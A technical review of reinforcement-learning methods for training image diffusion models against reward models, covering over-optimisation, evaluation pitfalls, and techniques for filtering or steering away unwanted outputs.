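A developer who has a scorer, which SPO and LPO require, can also train without recorded pairs. The image model generates new pictures throughout training, the scorer grades them, and the next update uses those grades. Researchers first trained image models this way in 2023. Since 2025, newer versions of the method have produced some of the largest measured gains in following prompts, but also clear cases of models that produce bad pictures despite high scores.

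### How well reward models predict people's choices

Developers usually build a reward model from a network that already relates pictures to text, such as CLIP. They fine-tune it on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, then test it on other pairs. Its accuracy is the percentage of test pairs in which the picture people chose gets the higher score. The 2026 version of the survey by Liu and colleagues collects these accuracies from earlier papers.

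| Scorer | ImageRewardDB | HPD v2 | MHP | Pick-a-Pic v1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 54.3 | 71.2 | 63.7 | 60.8 |
| Aesthetic score | 57.4 | 72.6 | 62.9 | 56.8 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 70.6 | 67.5 | 61.1 |
| PickScore | 62.9 | 79.8 | 69.5 | 70.5 |
| HPS v2 | 65.7 | 83.3 | 65.5 | 67.4 |
| MPS | 67.5 | 83.5 | 74.2 | – |

MHP is a dataset of 918,315 choices by 210 crowd workers, who judged aesthetics, detail and match to the prompt as well as overall quality. MPS is the reward model trained on it.

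Only two results exceed 80%, both on HPD v2, where some pairs compare an image from a good generator with one from a much weaker generator. On Pick-a-Pic, the aesthetic score does no better than random guessing. The survey concludes that reward models do best mainly on the datasets they were trained on. PickScore fits that pattern, but MPS beat ImageReward on ImageRewardDB and beat HPS v2 on HPD v2.

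These accuracies look less poor when compared with people's. ImageRewardDB annotators agreed with each other 65.3% of the time, and people guessing Pick-a-Pic users' choices were right 68.0% of the time, compared with 70.5% for PickScore. A good reward model therefore predicts a stranger's choice about as well as another person does. But these tests use ordinary pictures, whereas training pushes the generator towards the pictures the reward model scores highest, including those it scores too highly.

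### Weights, policy gradients and backpropagation

In 2023, Lee and colleagues used rewards as weights in ordinary fine-tuning. Their loss, as the survey gives it, is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\big[-r(x) \log p_\theta(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{pre}}\big[-\log p_\theta(x)\big]$$

The loss combines two averages. The first is over pictures that the model generated, each weighted by its reward, so a picture with a reward of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with 0.1. The second is over pre-training pictures, which limit overfitting. In practice, a denoising error replaces $-\log p_\theta(x)$.

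Black and colleagues turned this into a repeated cycle of generating and training, and tried $e^{\gamma r}$ as the weight. If the pictures come from the reference model, fitting the weighted pictures perfectly gives the KL-regularised optimum $p^*$ with $\beta = 1/\gamma$. However, the weights are never negative, so training can give a bad picture little weight but can't push the model away from it.

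Black and colleagues' main method, denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), treats each denoising step as a decision. The probability of a finished picture is intractable, but the probability of each step is not, and the gradient of the average reward needs only the steps:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(x_0)] = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)\right]$$

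If a picture earns a high reward, the update makes every step on its path more likely. Any program can supply the reward, because the update doesn't use the reward's gradient. A second version of DDPO reuses older paths. It weights each step by the ratio $\rho_t$ of its new probability to its old one, and clips the ratio near 1 to limit how far one batch can move the model.

DDPO did better than reward weighting in the paper that introduced it, but the survey describes such methods as noisy and unstable. Every denoising step receives the same reward, based on the finished image, so training needs many samples to identify which steps helped.

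DPOK, from Fan and colleagues, used ImageReward as the reward and added the KL penalty. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x_0)] - \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t) \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)\big)\big]$$

The sum is the path penalty that also underlies Diffusion-DPO. DPOK computes it on paths sampled from the model being trained, so unlike Diffusion-DPO's loss, it covers the pictures the model currently makes.

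The remaining early approach uses the fact that a reward model is itself a neural network. One can ask how its score would change with each number in the picture, and then how each of those numbers depends on the image model's weights:

$$\nabla_\theta\, r(x_0) = \left(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\top} \nabla_{x_0}\, r(x_0)$$

The reward model's gradient is far more informative than a single score, but storing what backpropagation needs for every denoising step takes too much memory. ReFL, the method from the *ImageReward* paper, stops at a random step, predicts the clean image from there and scores the prediction. DRaFT and AlignProp score the finished image and save memory with LoRA and gradient checkpointing, which recomputes intermediate results instead of storing them.

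These methods learn quickly, and they can exploit the scorer's errors just as quickly, because the gradient shows exactly which changes to the image would raise its score. According to the survey, DRaFT tested early stopping, a KL penalty and reducing the strength of the LoRA adapter to limit this, and the last worked best.

### Flow-GRPO: grading pictures against their group

Policy gradient methods need randomness to try different paths and to give each step a probability. The usual samplers for flow-matching models are deterministic after the starting noise is drawn. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds noise during sampling without changing the overall distribution at each noise level.

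Let $t$ run from 1 at pure noise to 0 at the picture, and let the velocity $v_\theta$ point from the picture towards the noise. An ordinary step of size $h$ subtracts $h v_\theta$. Flow-GRPO's step is

$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\left[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)v_\theta\big)\right] + \sigma_t \sqrt{h}\, \epsilon$$

The last term adds fresh noise, and the extra term in the bracket compensates by steering back towards likely images. Here $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, where $a$ sets the amount of randomness. With $a = 0.1$ the model explored too little and learned slowly. Values from 0.7 to 1.0 worked well, but values above that added so much noise that the images were ruined and the reward fell to zero.

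Flow-GRPO takes its way of grading from GRPO, a training method for language models. For each prompt the model makes 24 pictures, and picture $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Suppose the prompt asks for four giraffes. The counting reward is one minus the relative error, so a picture with three giraffes earns 0.75. Four pictures with rewards of 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5 have advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes the steps behind the first picture more likely and those behind the last less likely. For each step it maximises

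$$\min\big(\rho_t A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}$$

The grades are relative, so the pictures used for training needn't be good. Liu and colleagues sampled in 10 steps during training instead of the usual 40. This blurred fine details and shifted colours, but it made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the GenEval score rose from 63% to 95%, and the accuracy of text in images, such as the words on a sign, rose from 59% to 92%. Some of the skill carried over to larger numbers of objects than the model had trained on. After training to draw two to four objects, it drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%.

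### DiffusionNFT: grading finished pictures only

Flow-GRPO has to store whole denoising paths and can't use the most efficient samplers. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) returns to Diffusion-DPO's method of adding random noise to finished pictures.

Each picture's reward becomes a number $r$ between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a picture that is average for its prompt. Let $v$ be the correct velocity for the noised picture and $v_{\text{old}}$ the prediction of the model that made it. The loss is

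$$L = r\,\|v^+ - v\|^2 + (1-r)\,\|v^- - v\|^2$$

where $v^+ = v_{\text{old}} + \kappa(v_\theta - v_{\text{old}})$ and $v^- = v_{\text{old}} - \kappa(v_\theta - v_{\text{old}})$. The number $\kappa$ controls how cautious each update is. (The paper calls it beta, but it isn't the KL coefficient.)

The effect is easier to see after expanding the squares. With $d = v_\theta - v_{\text{old}}$ for the change in the prediction and $g = v - v_{\text{old}}$ for the old model's miss,

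$$L = \kappa^2 \|d\|^2 - 2\kappa(2r - 1)\, d \cdot g + \text{constant}$$

The loss for one picture is lowest at $d = (2r-1)g/\kappa$. A picture with $r = 0.8$ moves the prediction towards its own velocity, one with $r = 0.2$ moves it away by the same amount, and an average one, with $r = 0.5$, has no effect. The squared term limits how far the prediction moves away.

Without classifier-free guidance, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scores 0.24 on GenEval. DiffusionNFT raised this score to 0.98 in about 1,000 iterations, still without guidance, while Flow-GRPO needed guidance and over 5,000 iterations to reach 0.95. Across four tasks, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times as fast as Flow-GRPO in running time. Leaving out guidance also halves the network passes per picture.

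Zheng and colleagues then trained one model on five rewards and tested it on those and three others. The table compares it with the original model, sampled with guidance, and with a Flow-GRPO model trained only on PickScore.

| Measure | Original | Flow-GRPO on PickScore | DiffusionNFT on five rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval (trained by DiffusionNFT) | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Text accuracy (trained by DiffusionNFT) | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
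| PickScore (trained by both) | 22.34 | 23.50 | 23.80 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.36 | 5.90 | 6.01 |
| ImageReward | 0.85 | 1.29 | 1.49 |

Training on PickScore alone made the model worse at drawing the right objects, so the range of rewards matters.

DiffusionNFT is also fragile. Rewards collapsed almost at once without the $v^-$ term, and they also collapsed when the newest version of the model generated each round's pictures. Zheng and colleagues therefore generate pictures with a moving average of recent versions, but how quickly that average should update differs from task to task.

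### Two repairs from 2026

*DiffusionART* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the collapse to DiffusionNFT's implicit assumption that the model's predicted velocity equals the average velocity obtained by adding noise to the model's own pictures. This would be true of a perfectly trained model, but it isn't true of a real one, so every update includes a push related to the gap between the two velocities. This gap has nothing to do with picture quality. Good and bad pictures push in opposite directions along it, so the effects partly cancel when training uses both kinds, and training on either kind alone doesn't work.

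They also tested why the moving average helps. Training still collapsed when they kept the slowly changing source of pictures but removed the pull back towards the old model, so the pull evidently provides the stability.

DiffusionART avoids the faulty comparison by finding one direction of improvement for each prompt:

$$G \propto \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} (R_i - \bar{R})(x_i - \bar{x})$$

Here $x_i$ are the $K$ finished pictures, and bars mark averages. Training rescales $G$ to a fixed size and adds it to the model's prediction at every step of the paths that produced the pictures. A second update on each batch pulls back any prediction that has moved too far. With two pictures, $G$ is the latent of the better one minus the latent of the worse one, which seems crude because the subtraction ignores what the pictures show.

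On the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1-dev, DiffusionART reached a GenEval score of 0.968, compared with 0.849 for DiffusionNFT and 0.837 for a faster version of Flow-GRPO. Wan and colleagues used DiffusionNFT settings tuned for another model, so the test shows that DiffusionART needs less tuning, but DiffusionNFT might still match it with better settings. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with tuned settings, the two methods learned at similar speeds.

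DiffusionART can also learn from pairwise labels. With the video generator HunyuanVideo, training on two samples per prompt gave a final visual-quality score of 12.2, no worse than the 12.1 from eight, and took 261 GPU hours instead of 883. Training on full numerical grades with eight samples gave 13.6, so reducing the grades to wins and losses lowered the visual-quality score.

Luo (2026), in *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Instantaneous Trajectory Distribution Matching*, starts from the same gap but repairs it differently. The method, iTDM, trains a small extra LoRA adapter to learn the average velocity $v_q$ of the generated pictures. Picture $i$, with correct velocity $v_i$, then moves the prediction in proportion to

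$$A_i\,(v_i - v_q)$$

At any noisy image, the differences $v_i - v_q$ average to zero. Adding the same amount to every reward therefore changes nothing on average, as it should when only relative quality matters. If another prediction replaces $v_q$, the differences no longer average to zero, and subtracting the group's average reward introduces a drift. A separate penalty keeps the model close to the original.

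Classifier-free guidance makes this problem worse, because the guided pictures don't match the network's unguided prediction. When Luo trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on guided pictures, iTDM reached a text accuracy of 0.96, while DiffusionNFT reached 0.70. On GenEval2, a harder successor to GenEval, iTDM reached 0.75 nearly three times as fast as competing methods and later rose to 0.87.

### Fixed pairs and fresh samples

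Diffusion-DPO's main advantage is that it needs little compute, at four network passes per pair. Flow-GRPO needs 240 passes to make 24 pictures for one prompt, or 480 with guidance, before it can begin an update. Paying people to grade pictures at that rate is impractical, so training on fresh samples requires a reward model or a task that a program can check.

DPO also uses less of the available information. *Arena as Offline Reward* (2026) notes that DPO learns only which picture won, not by how much, and tries to estimate the margin from the known abilities of the models that made the two pictures.

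A fixed dataset also goes out of date as training proceeds. Its pairs show the strengths and faults of the models that made them, but the model being trained soon makes different pictures. Fresh samples show that model's current faults. As a compromise, *OP-GRPO* (2026) reuses older samples and weights them by how likely the current model is to produce them, which corrects for the mismatch.

Liu and colleagues compared Flow-GRPO with several other methods, using the same group size and rewards. Supervised fine-tuning copied the best picture in each group, DPO contrasted the best with the worst, and reward weighting used them all. Each method had one version that sampled only from the original model and another that replaced the sampling model with the current one every 40 steps. Flow-GRPO scored highest on both PickScore and GenEval. DPO on fresh samples came second and beat DPO on samples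 from the original model, while reward weighting did not improve over time. DPO on fresh samples could collapse if beta was too small.

*Towards General Preference Alignment* tested training on fresh samples with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Averaged over five automatic measures, DPO's win rate over the original model was 74.9% with fresh pairs and 65.1% with Pick-a-Pic pairs. Supervised fine-tuning did better on Pick-a-Pic winners (71.4%) than on fresh pictures (50.9%). The fresh pictures were mediocre because they came from a quick sampler with few steps, so the model gained little from copying them. DPO can still learn from the difference between two mediocre pictures.

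Luo's experiments on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium provide the cleanest comparison. They tested four methods, training on pictures from either the original model or the model as it improved, with guidance in both cases. AWM and DGPO are two other methods that train on finished pictures. The original model scores 0.63 on GenEval, 0.59 on text and 21.72 on PickScore.

| Method | GenEval, original / current | Text accuracy, original / current | PickScore, original / current |
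|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionNFT | 0.52 / 0.89 | 0.53 / 0.70 | 20.17 / 22.75 |
| AWM | 0.75 / 0.93 | 0.85 / 0.75 | 21.71 / 22.80 |
| DGPO | 0.78 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.76 | 22.13 / 22.37 |
| iTDM | 0.87 / 0.97 | 0.92 / 0.96 | 22.26 / 24.08 |

Training on fresh samples worked better in 10 of the 12 comparisons. In the other two, AWM and DGPO got worse at drawing text, so an unstable method can lose more from training on its own guided output than it gains from up-to-date data.

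Luo also trained Diffusion-DPO on pairs from the original model, reaching 0.69 on GenEval. iTDM reached 0.77 with the same pairs, 0.87 with larger groups from the original model, and 0.97 with fresh samples. Fresh samples therefore account for only part of the newer methods' large lead over Diffusion-DPO on GenEval. They account for most of it on PickScore, where switching to iTDM and using larger groups raised the score from 21.87 to 22.26, and fresh samples raised it to 24.08.

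The better approach also depends on the task. The survey cites theoretical work showing that a separate reward model needs less data when good pictures are easier to recognise than to make, and that DPO has the advantage in the long run when the true reward is very complicated. Counting giraffes is much easier than drawing the right number, which fits the large gains on GenEval. Taste in pictures is harder to score, and the gains there are smaller and harder to verify.

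### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means that a reward model's score rises while people find the pictures worse. It can happen even when the reward model isn't bad. Suppose each score is the sum of a picture's real quality and an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. If training favours the highest-scoring of 24 pictures, on average half of its lead over the average picture comes from the error. Repeating this thousands of times teaches the diffusion model to make pictures that the reward model overrates.

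Typically, real quality first improves as the score rises and later falls. The survey cites research that found this pattern regular enough to predict. Rewards computed by a program have the same problem, since a program that counts giraffes gives the same score whether or not they look good.

Liu and colleagues measured the damage by training Flow-GRPO with and without its KL penalty. They checked quality on DrawBench, a set of varied prompts that neither version trained on.

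| Training reward and penalty | Score on the trained task | Aesthetic score | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval, no KL | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval, with KL | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text accuracy, no KL | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text accuracy, with KL | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore, no KL | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
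| PickScore, with KL | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

The problem is clearest in the GenEval rows. Training reached 0.95 both with and without the penalty, but without it the DeQA score for perceptual quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77. The penalty slowed training, but it prevented most of that loss while allowing the same final reward. Stopping the unpenalised run early would not have achieved the same result.

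A KL penalty doesn't always prevent image quality from falling. Luo trained models to draw text without guidance, using the same penalty strength for every method. DiffusionNFT reached an accuracy of 0.97, but its aesthetic score on DrawBench was 3.52, compared with 5.13 for the unguided original, and its HPS v2.1 score fell from 20.40 to 14.86. The methods compared with iTDM tended to put legible words on plain backgrounds and omit the rest of the scene. iTDM lost less quality, but its HPS v2.1 score still fell to 18.25. With guidance, it scored 27.98, about the same as the guided original's 27.90.

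Other remedies change the reward. *SAIL* (2026) found that DPO on fresh samples with only an aesthetic reward greatly improved the aesthetic score but did little for preference scores or prompt-following. DiffusionNFT's model, trained with five rewards, improved on all of these, but combining rewards requires deciding how much each one counts. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a reward for pictures without visible faults, which reduced faults and made the pictures more realistic in several training set-ups.

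Kang and colleagues cite over-optimisation as a reason to use methods like DPO, which have no reward model to exploit. This is an advantage, but DPO can still damage pictures. In long training runs, denoising errors rose and colours became oversaturated.

### Loss of variety

Liu and colleagues found that without the KL penalty, the model trained on PickScore drew everything in one style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical pictures for the same prompt. Keeping the penalty preserved the variety. The PickScore rows of the table do not show this loss of variety.

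The formula for $p^*$ predicts this collapse when beta is close to zero. None of the scores in the table can detect it, because each is computed from a single picture.

Variety can also fall because GRPO-style training compares pictures within a group. When the pictures all look alike, they get similar grades, and the model has few alternatives from which to learn to produce varied pictures again. It is therefore better to prevent the collapse than to try to reverse it.

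### Grading a model with its own reward

If a developer trains a model on PickScore and then reports a higher PickScore, the result shows that the optimisation worked, but not that people like the pictures more, because a model that exploits PickScore's mistakes gets the same high score as one that has improved. The survey calls this "evaluation hacking".

Checking results with a different scorer helps less than one might hope, because many scorers build on CLIP or learned from similar pictures and can share the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues suggest that image quality survived PickScore training without a KL penalty because PickScore overlaps with the measures they used to check quality. Luo reports that iTDM, after training on PickScore, won on all seven "unseen" measures, but one of the seven is PickScore itself on new prompts. Winning on that measure shows that the gain carries over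 to other prompts, but it doesn't show that the reward was right.

*When Optimization Meets Human Intent*, a survey by Yan and Cheng (2026), also argues, more broadly, that automatic measures may share the training objective's assumptions, so scores on both can improve even if nobody prefers the result. Diffusion-DPO's PickScore results are partly circular too, because Diffusion-DPO and PickScore are usually both trained on Pick-a-Pic.

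A rising reward is still better evidence of improvement when unrelated scores hold steady. In another test, Luo used iTDM to train FLUX.3 Klein Base, a 5.6-billion-parameter model, on the reward model HPSv3++. Without guidance, the trained model beat the guided original on five of seven other measures, including DeQA (4.46 against 4.27). But its CLIP score was clearly lower (26.2 against 28.3), so it may follow prompts less closely. Blind comparisons by people would be a better test of whether the model improved than another automated score.

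### What developers of released models use

According to the survey, Stability AI applied Diffusion-DPO to Stable Diffusion 3 and also used DPO-tuned models to make SD3-Turbo, a faster version. At that time, reinforcement learning for flow-matching models had barely begun.

Alibaba's Qwen team used reward models and fresh samples to train its 2026 image generator. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on several rewards at once, for both generation and editing, and reports better textures and more realistic images. The later *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) describes the reward models in more detail. For generation, separate models score the match to the prompt, the aesthetics and the quality of portraits. For editing, the scores reflect whether the generator followed the instruction and kept the person's face recognisable.

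The training method is a form of GRPO. The team selects prompts by how much the rewards vary within a group of pictures, presumably because a group of equally good pictures provides nothing to learn from. It also adjusts the weight of each reward for different categories of prompt. The team trains one model for generation and another for editing, then finally trains a single model to imitate both by matching their velocities along its own denoising paths.

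The trained model gained 78 Elo points over the base model in a text-to-image arena and 93 in an editing arena. Elo ratings are calculated from pairwise contests, and, as with Bradley–Terry scores, the gap between two ratings gives the probability that one model beats the other. A 78-point lead means winning about 61% of direct comparisons, and a 93-point lead means winning about 63%. These gains are moderate compared with the rise from 63% to 95% on GenEval, where a program can check the answer.

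## Blocking a class of outputs: filters, guided sampling and concept erasure

An image generator can improve its arena ranking and still produce images that its developer wants to block. Blocking them usually requires different tools, most of which need neither preference pairs nor a reward for good images.

### Five points at which to block an image

| Where blocking acts | What the developer does | What stays as it was |
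|---|---|---|
| Training data | Removes unwanted pictures before training | Nothing for certain, because the whole model learns from different data |
| Prompt | Refuses certain requests | The model, and every picture for an accepted prompt |
| Sampling | Steers the denoising steps | The weights |
| Weights | Edits or retrains part of the model | The way users generate pictures, and its cost |
| Finished image | Withholds pictures that a classifier flags | The model, and every picture that passes |

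Filtering the training data can fix a problem in a finished model only if the model is trained again, which Yoon and colleagues estimate can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars for a large diffusion model. Refusing prompts is cheap, but it can't catch faults that the prompt didn't ask for, such as the stray text that Stable Diffusion added to pictures of people.

A filter on finished images comes closest to the definition of censoring. If its classifier makes no mistakes and the program draws a new picture after each rejection, the pictures that reach the user follow the censored distribution exactly. This procedure is called rejection sampling. If 10% of the model's pictures are forbidden, each permitted one takes 1.1 attempts on average. If 68.6% are forbidden, which is the share of one model's tench pictures that showed a human face, each permitted one takes 3.2.

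### The safeguards of a commercial generator

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes safeguards at three of the five points:

1. Classifiers help to keep harmful material, such as sexual content involving minors, out of the training data.
2. Before generation, a language model checks each request against OpenAI's policies and refuses those that break them.
3. A monitor, which is a separate model that can read both text and pictures, checks the prompt and any picture the user has uploaded.
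4. The same monitor checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

OpenAI does not describe steering the sampling process or editing weights to remove a concept. The card also does not specify whether the generator is a diffusion model, but checks on prompts and finished pictures work the same way for any generator.

OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. With the Sunburst model, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe image, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to an unsafe image that got through. With the Flare model, unsafe images got through for 1.41% of the prompts. The split between safe images and blocks depended heavily on the subject. Sunburst made a safe image for 87.7% of hateful prompts but only 10.4% of sexual prompts, and the safeguards blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts.

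A safeguard should also let harmless requests through, but these results can't show how often the safeguards block them, because all the test prompts were hostile. A filter that blocked everything would have scored a perfect 0% for unsafe pictures. When OpenAI released the next version in November, people were making 4 billion images a week with its tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). At that volume, wrongly blocking one picture in a thousand would affect about 4 million a week.

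A model trained on filtered data still needs checks on its prompts and outputs. Microsoft's *MAI Image 2.5 Data Card* says the company used safety classifiers to remove sensitive pictures from its training data. The *MAI Image 2.6 Model Card*, which covers the next version, still assumes that image models can produce harmful content despite such measures, and says that Microsoft also filters prompts and outputs.

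### Steering with a small classifier

Yoon and colleagues wanted to produce the censored distribution without throwing away finished pictures or retraining the image model. Their method is a form of guided sampling. A person clicks on the malign pictures, meaning those with the unwanted feature, in a grid of the model's outputs. A small classifier trained on these yes-or-no labels then steers every denoising step.

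The formula follows from a second interpretation of the noise prediction. Let $p_t(x_t)$ be the probability of a noisy image $x_t$ at noise level $t$. The best possible noise prediction equals $-\sigma_t \nabla \log p_t(x_t)$, where $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the image. Removing the predicted noise therefore moves the image towards more probable images.

Now let $b_t(x_t)$ be the chance that $x_t$ came from a benign picture. By Bayes' rule, noisy versions of the permitted pictures have a probability proportional to $p_t(x_t)\, b_t(x_t)$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the correct prediction for the censored distribution is the old one plus a term from the classifier:

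$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) - g\, \sigma_t \nabla \log b_t(x_t)$$

with the guidance weight $g$ equal to 1. With an exact classifier and small enough steps, this would produce the censored distribution.

When a classifier ends in a sigmoid, as most do, the gradient of $\log b_t$ contains the factor $1 - b_t$. This factor is 0.9 for an image with a 10% chance of being benign and 0.01 for one with a 99% chance. Steering is therefore strong when a malign image is forming and almost absent otherwise, as it should be for censoring.

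Yoon and colleagues often set $g$ above 1, using 4 for Stable Diffusion and 5 for the tench. They describe this as a heuristic meant to sample in proportion to $p_{\text{ref}}(x)\, b(x)^g$. It also makes permitted pictures less likely when the classifier rates them as less than certain to be benign. With $g = 4$, a picture rated 90% likely to be benign keeps only 66% of its original weight.

A classifier for noisy images has to be trained on noisy images, and few ready-made ones exist. For the harder tasks, Yoon and colleagues started from ResNet18, an image-recognition network pretrained on ordinary photographs. It steered poorly when applied directly to noisy images, so they gave it the diffusion model's current guess at the clean image, $\hat{x}_0$, and used the gradient of $\log b(\hat{x}_0)$. This version has no mathematical guarantee, because the guess is an average over many possible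 pictures and the classifier's output for that average can differ from its average output across the pictures.

Two additions from earlier work on guidance strengthen the steering. In backward guidance, the sampler adjusts its estimate of the clean image with five small steps in the direction that raises $\log b$, then computes the noise prediction that would have produced the adjusted estimate. In recurrence, the sampler performs each denoising step four times, adding the noise back before each repeat, which quadruples the number of passes through the diffusion network.

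### Learning from ten bad pictures

When malign pictures are rare, a person may look through a hundred pictures to find ten of them. A classifier trained on such an uneven set could be right most of the time by labelling everything benign. To avoid this, Yoon and colleagues trained five classifiers, each on all the malign pictures and an equally large random sample of the benign ones. Their training loss also penalised mistakes on malign pictures more heavily than mistakes on benign ones.

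The final estimate is the product of the five classifiers' outputs, so one low output is enough to lower it. If four classifiers give a picture 0.9 and the fifth gives it 0.1, the product is 0.07. The estimate is conservative even when all five outputs are high, since five outputs of 0.9 multiply to 0.59.

The table shows the percentage of malign pictures before and after censoring. The last column gives the results with recurrence added and, for the sevens and bedrooms, backward guidance as well.

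| Blocked feature | Malign examples | Labelling time | Before | One classifier | Five classifiers | Five, with additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten sevens with a crossbar | 10 | under 2 minutes | 11.9 | 1.30 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Watermarks on churches | 30 | about 3 minutes | 11.4 | 3.02 | 1.36 | 0.76 |
| "Broken" bedrooms | 100 | about 15 minutes | 12.6 | 8.68 | 4.56 | 1.36 |
| Stray text in Stable Diffusion | 100 | up to 5 minutes | 23.7 | 7.10 | 3.86 | 1.24 |

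The larger total number of benign pictures used to train the five classifiers doesn't explain the improvement. A single classifier trained on all the same pictures left watermarks on 3.84% of the churches, compared with 3.02% for a classifier trained on less data. The classifier with more data also did worse on stray text.

The bedroom images needed the most labels, about 900, because an image can be "broken" in many ways. Yoon and colleagues listed seven criteria, including distorted beds, crooked walls and unrecognisable objects. They did not count garbled text on a poster.

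In the church pictures, the stock-photo watermark consisted of a logo, a web address and faint white lines. The labels covered only the logo and the address, but the lines became rarer too, because they usually appeared with the other two. This side effect was welcome, but a classifier trained with only 30 bad examples could just as easily learn to block something harmless that happens to appear with the fault.

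### Repeated rounds of labelling

Tench pictures needed a different procedure because most of those from the original model showed a human face. Yoon and colleagues labelled ten pictures with faces and ten without, trained a classifier on them and used it to steer the model. They then labelled ten more of each from the steered model's output, added them to the training set and retrained the classifier. Three rounds took no more than three minutes of labelling in total.

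The share of pictures with faces fell to 17.8% after one round, 7.5% after two and 2.2% after three. Backward guidance and recurrence reduced it further, to 1.0%. Labelling the same total number of pictures from the original model in one round left 6.8%. The later rounds help because they add faces the classifier missed to its training data. Repeated rounds don't suit rare faults, because once the first has reduced malign pictures to about 1%, finding ten more means looking through roughly a thousand.

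### Guidance compared with rejection

Yoon and colleagues also tried the simpler method of generating tench pictures normally and discarding those that the first-round classifier scored below a threshold. Faces appeared in 32.0% of the accepted pictures with a threshold of 0.5 and in 29.8% with a threshold of 0.8, compared with 17.8% when the same classifier was used for guidance. The classifier accepted only 28.2% of pictures at the lower threshold and 25.5% at the higher one, so each accepted picture took an average of about 3.5 and 3.9 attempts respectively.

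These figures imply that the classifier was crude. At the lower threshold, it must have passed about 13% of the pictures with faces and rejected nearly 40% of those without. Guidance may be less affected by such errors because it uses the classifier at all 1,000 denoising steps, while rejection uses it only once, at the end.

Rejection is better suited to the bedrooms. With all five classifiers, it left 4.16% broken pictures at the lower threshold and 2.30% at the higher one, compared with 4.56% for plain guidance. Only guidance with the two additions did better, at 1.36%, but recurrence alone makes that version take four times as many network passes. Rejection at the higher threshold accepted 55.8% of pictures, or about 1.8 attempts for each accepted picture. For a fault that affects one picture in eight, I think rejecting and resampling is the more efficient choice, unless the difference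 of about one percentage point matters.

### Thousands of labels to check the result

Training the classifiers took a few dozen to a few hundred labels, but checking the results took thousands. Each percentage is an average over five trials of 500 pictures (1,000 for the tench), so 0.42% means about two bad pictures in a trial of 500. The researchers labelled the pictures themselves, which matters little for crossbars and faces but more for broken bedrooms.

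They judged variety by eye, from pages of samples. This is the weakest part of the evidence, because the multiplied classifiers, the uneven training loss and the high guidance weights all make the method more likely to exclude permitted pictures. Measuring variety before and after censoring would show how much of the permitted range remained. The method also does nothing to improve the permitted pictures, as its goal implies.

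### Censoring faulty engineering designs

*Censored Sampling for Topology Design* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2025) applies the same idea to engineering. TopoDiff, an existing diffusion model, designs load-bearing structures by generating an image of where the material should go. Some of its designs don't connect to their supports, and others contain floating pieces. TopoDiff's automatic check for floating pieces misses some cases that a person spots at once.

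Kim and colleagues trained one small classifier for each fault, typically on fewer than 100 labelled designs, and added both classifiers' gradients to the denoising steps. They used the floating-piece classifier only at low noise, because its predictions were unreliable before a design had taken shape.

The method was tested on 100 combinations of loads and supports, with three designs for each. Connection faults fell from 48.3% to 31.3% after the first round of labelling and to 28.7% after the second, though the second drop was well within the reported variation. Floating pieces rose slightly to 7.3% of designs after the first round, then fell to 4.67% after the second.

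Connections do improve, but by much less than in any result Yoon and colleagues reported. This is probably because every design problem has its own loads and supports, so a few dozen labels cover only a small part of what can go wrong. Kim and colleagues also point out that their method treats the two faults as independent, although fixing one may cause the other, and that yes-or-no labels can't record degrees of quality.

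### Steering away from a named concept

If the unwanted thing has a name that the model understands, even a few minutes of labelling may be unnecessary. Classifier-free guidance moves the noise prediction towards a prompt $c$, and the same arithmetic can move it away from a forbidden concept $k$, such as "nudity":

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(\varnothing) + w\,[\epsilon_\theta(c) - \epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)] - m_t\,[\epsilon_\theta(k) - \epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)]$$

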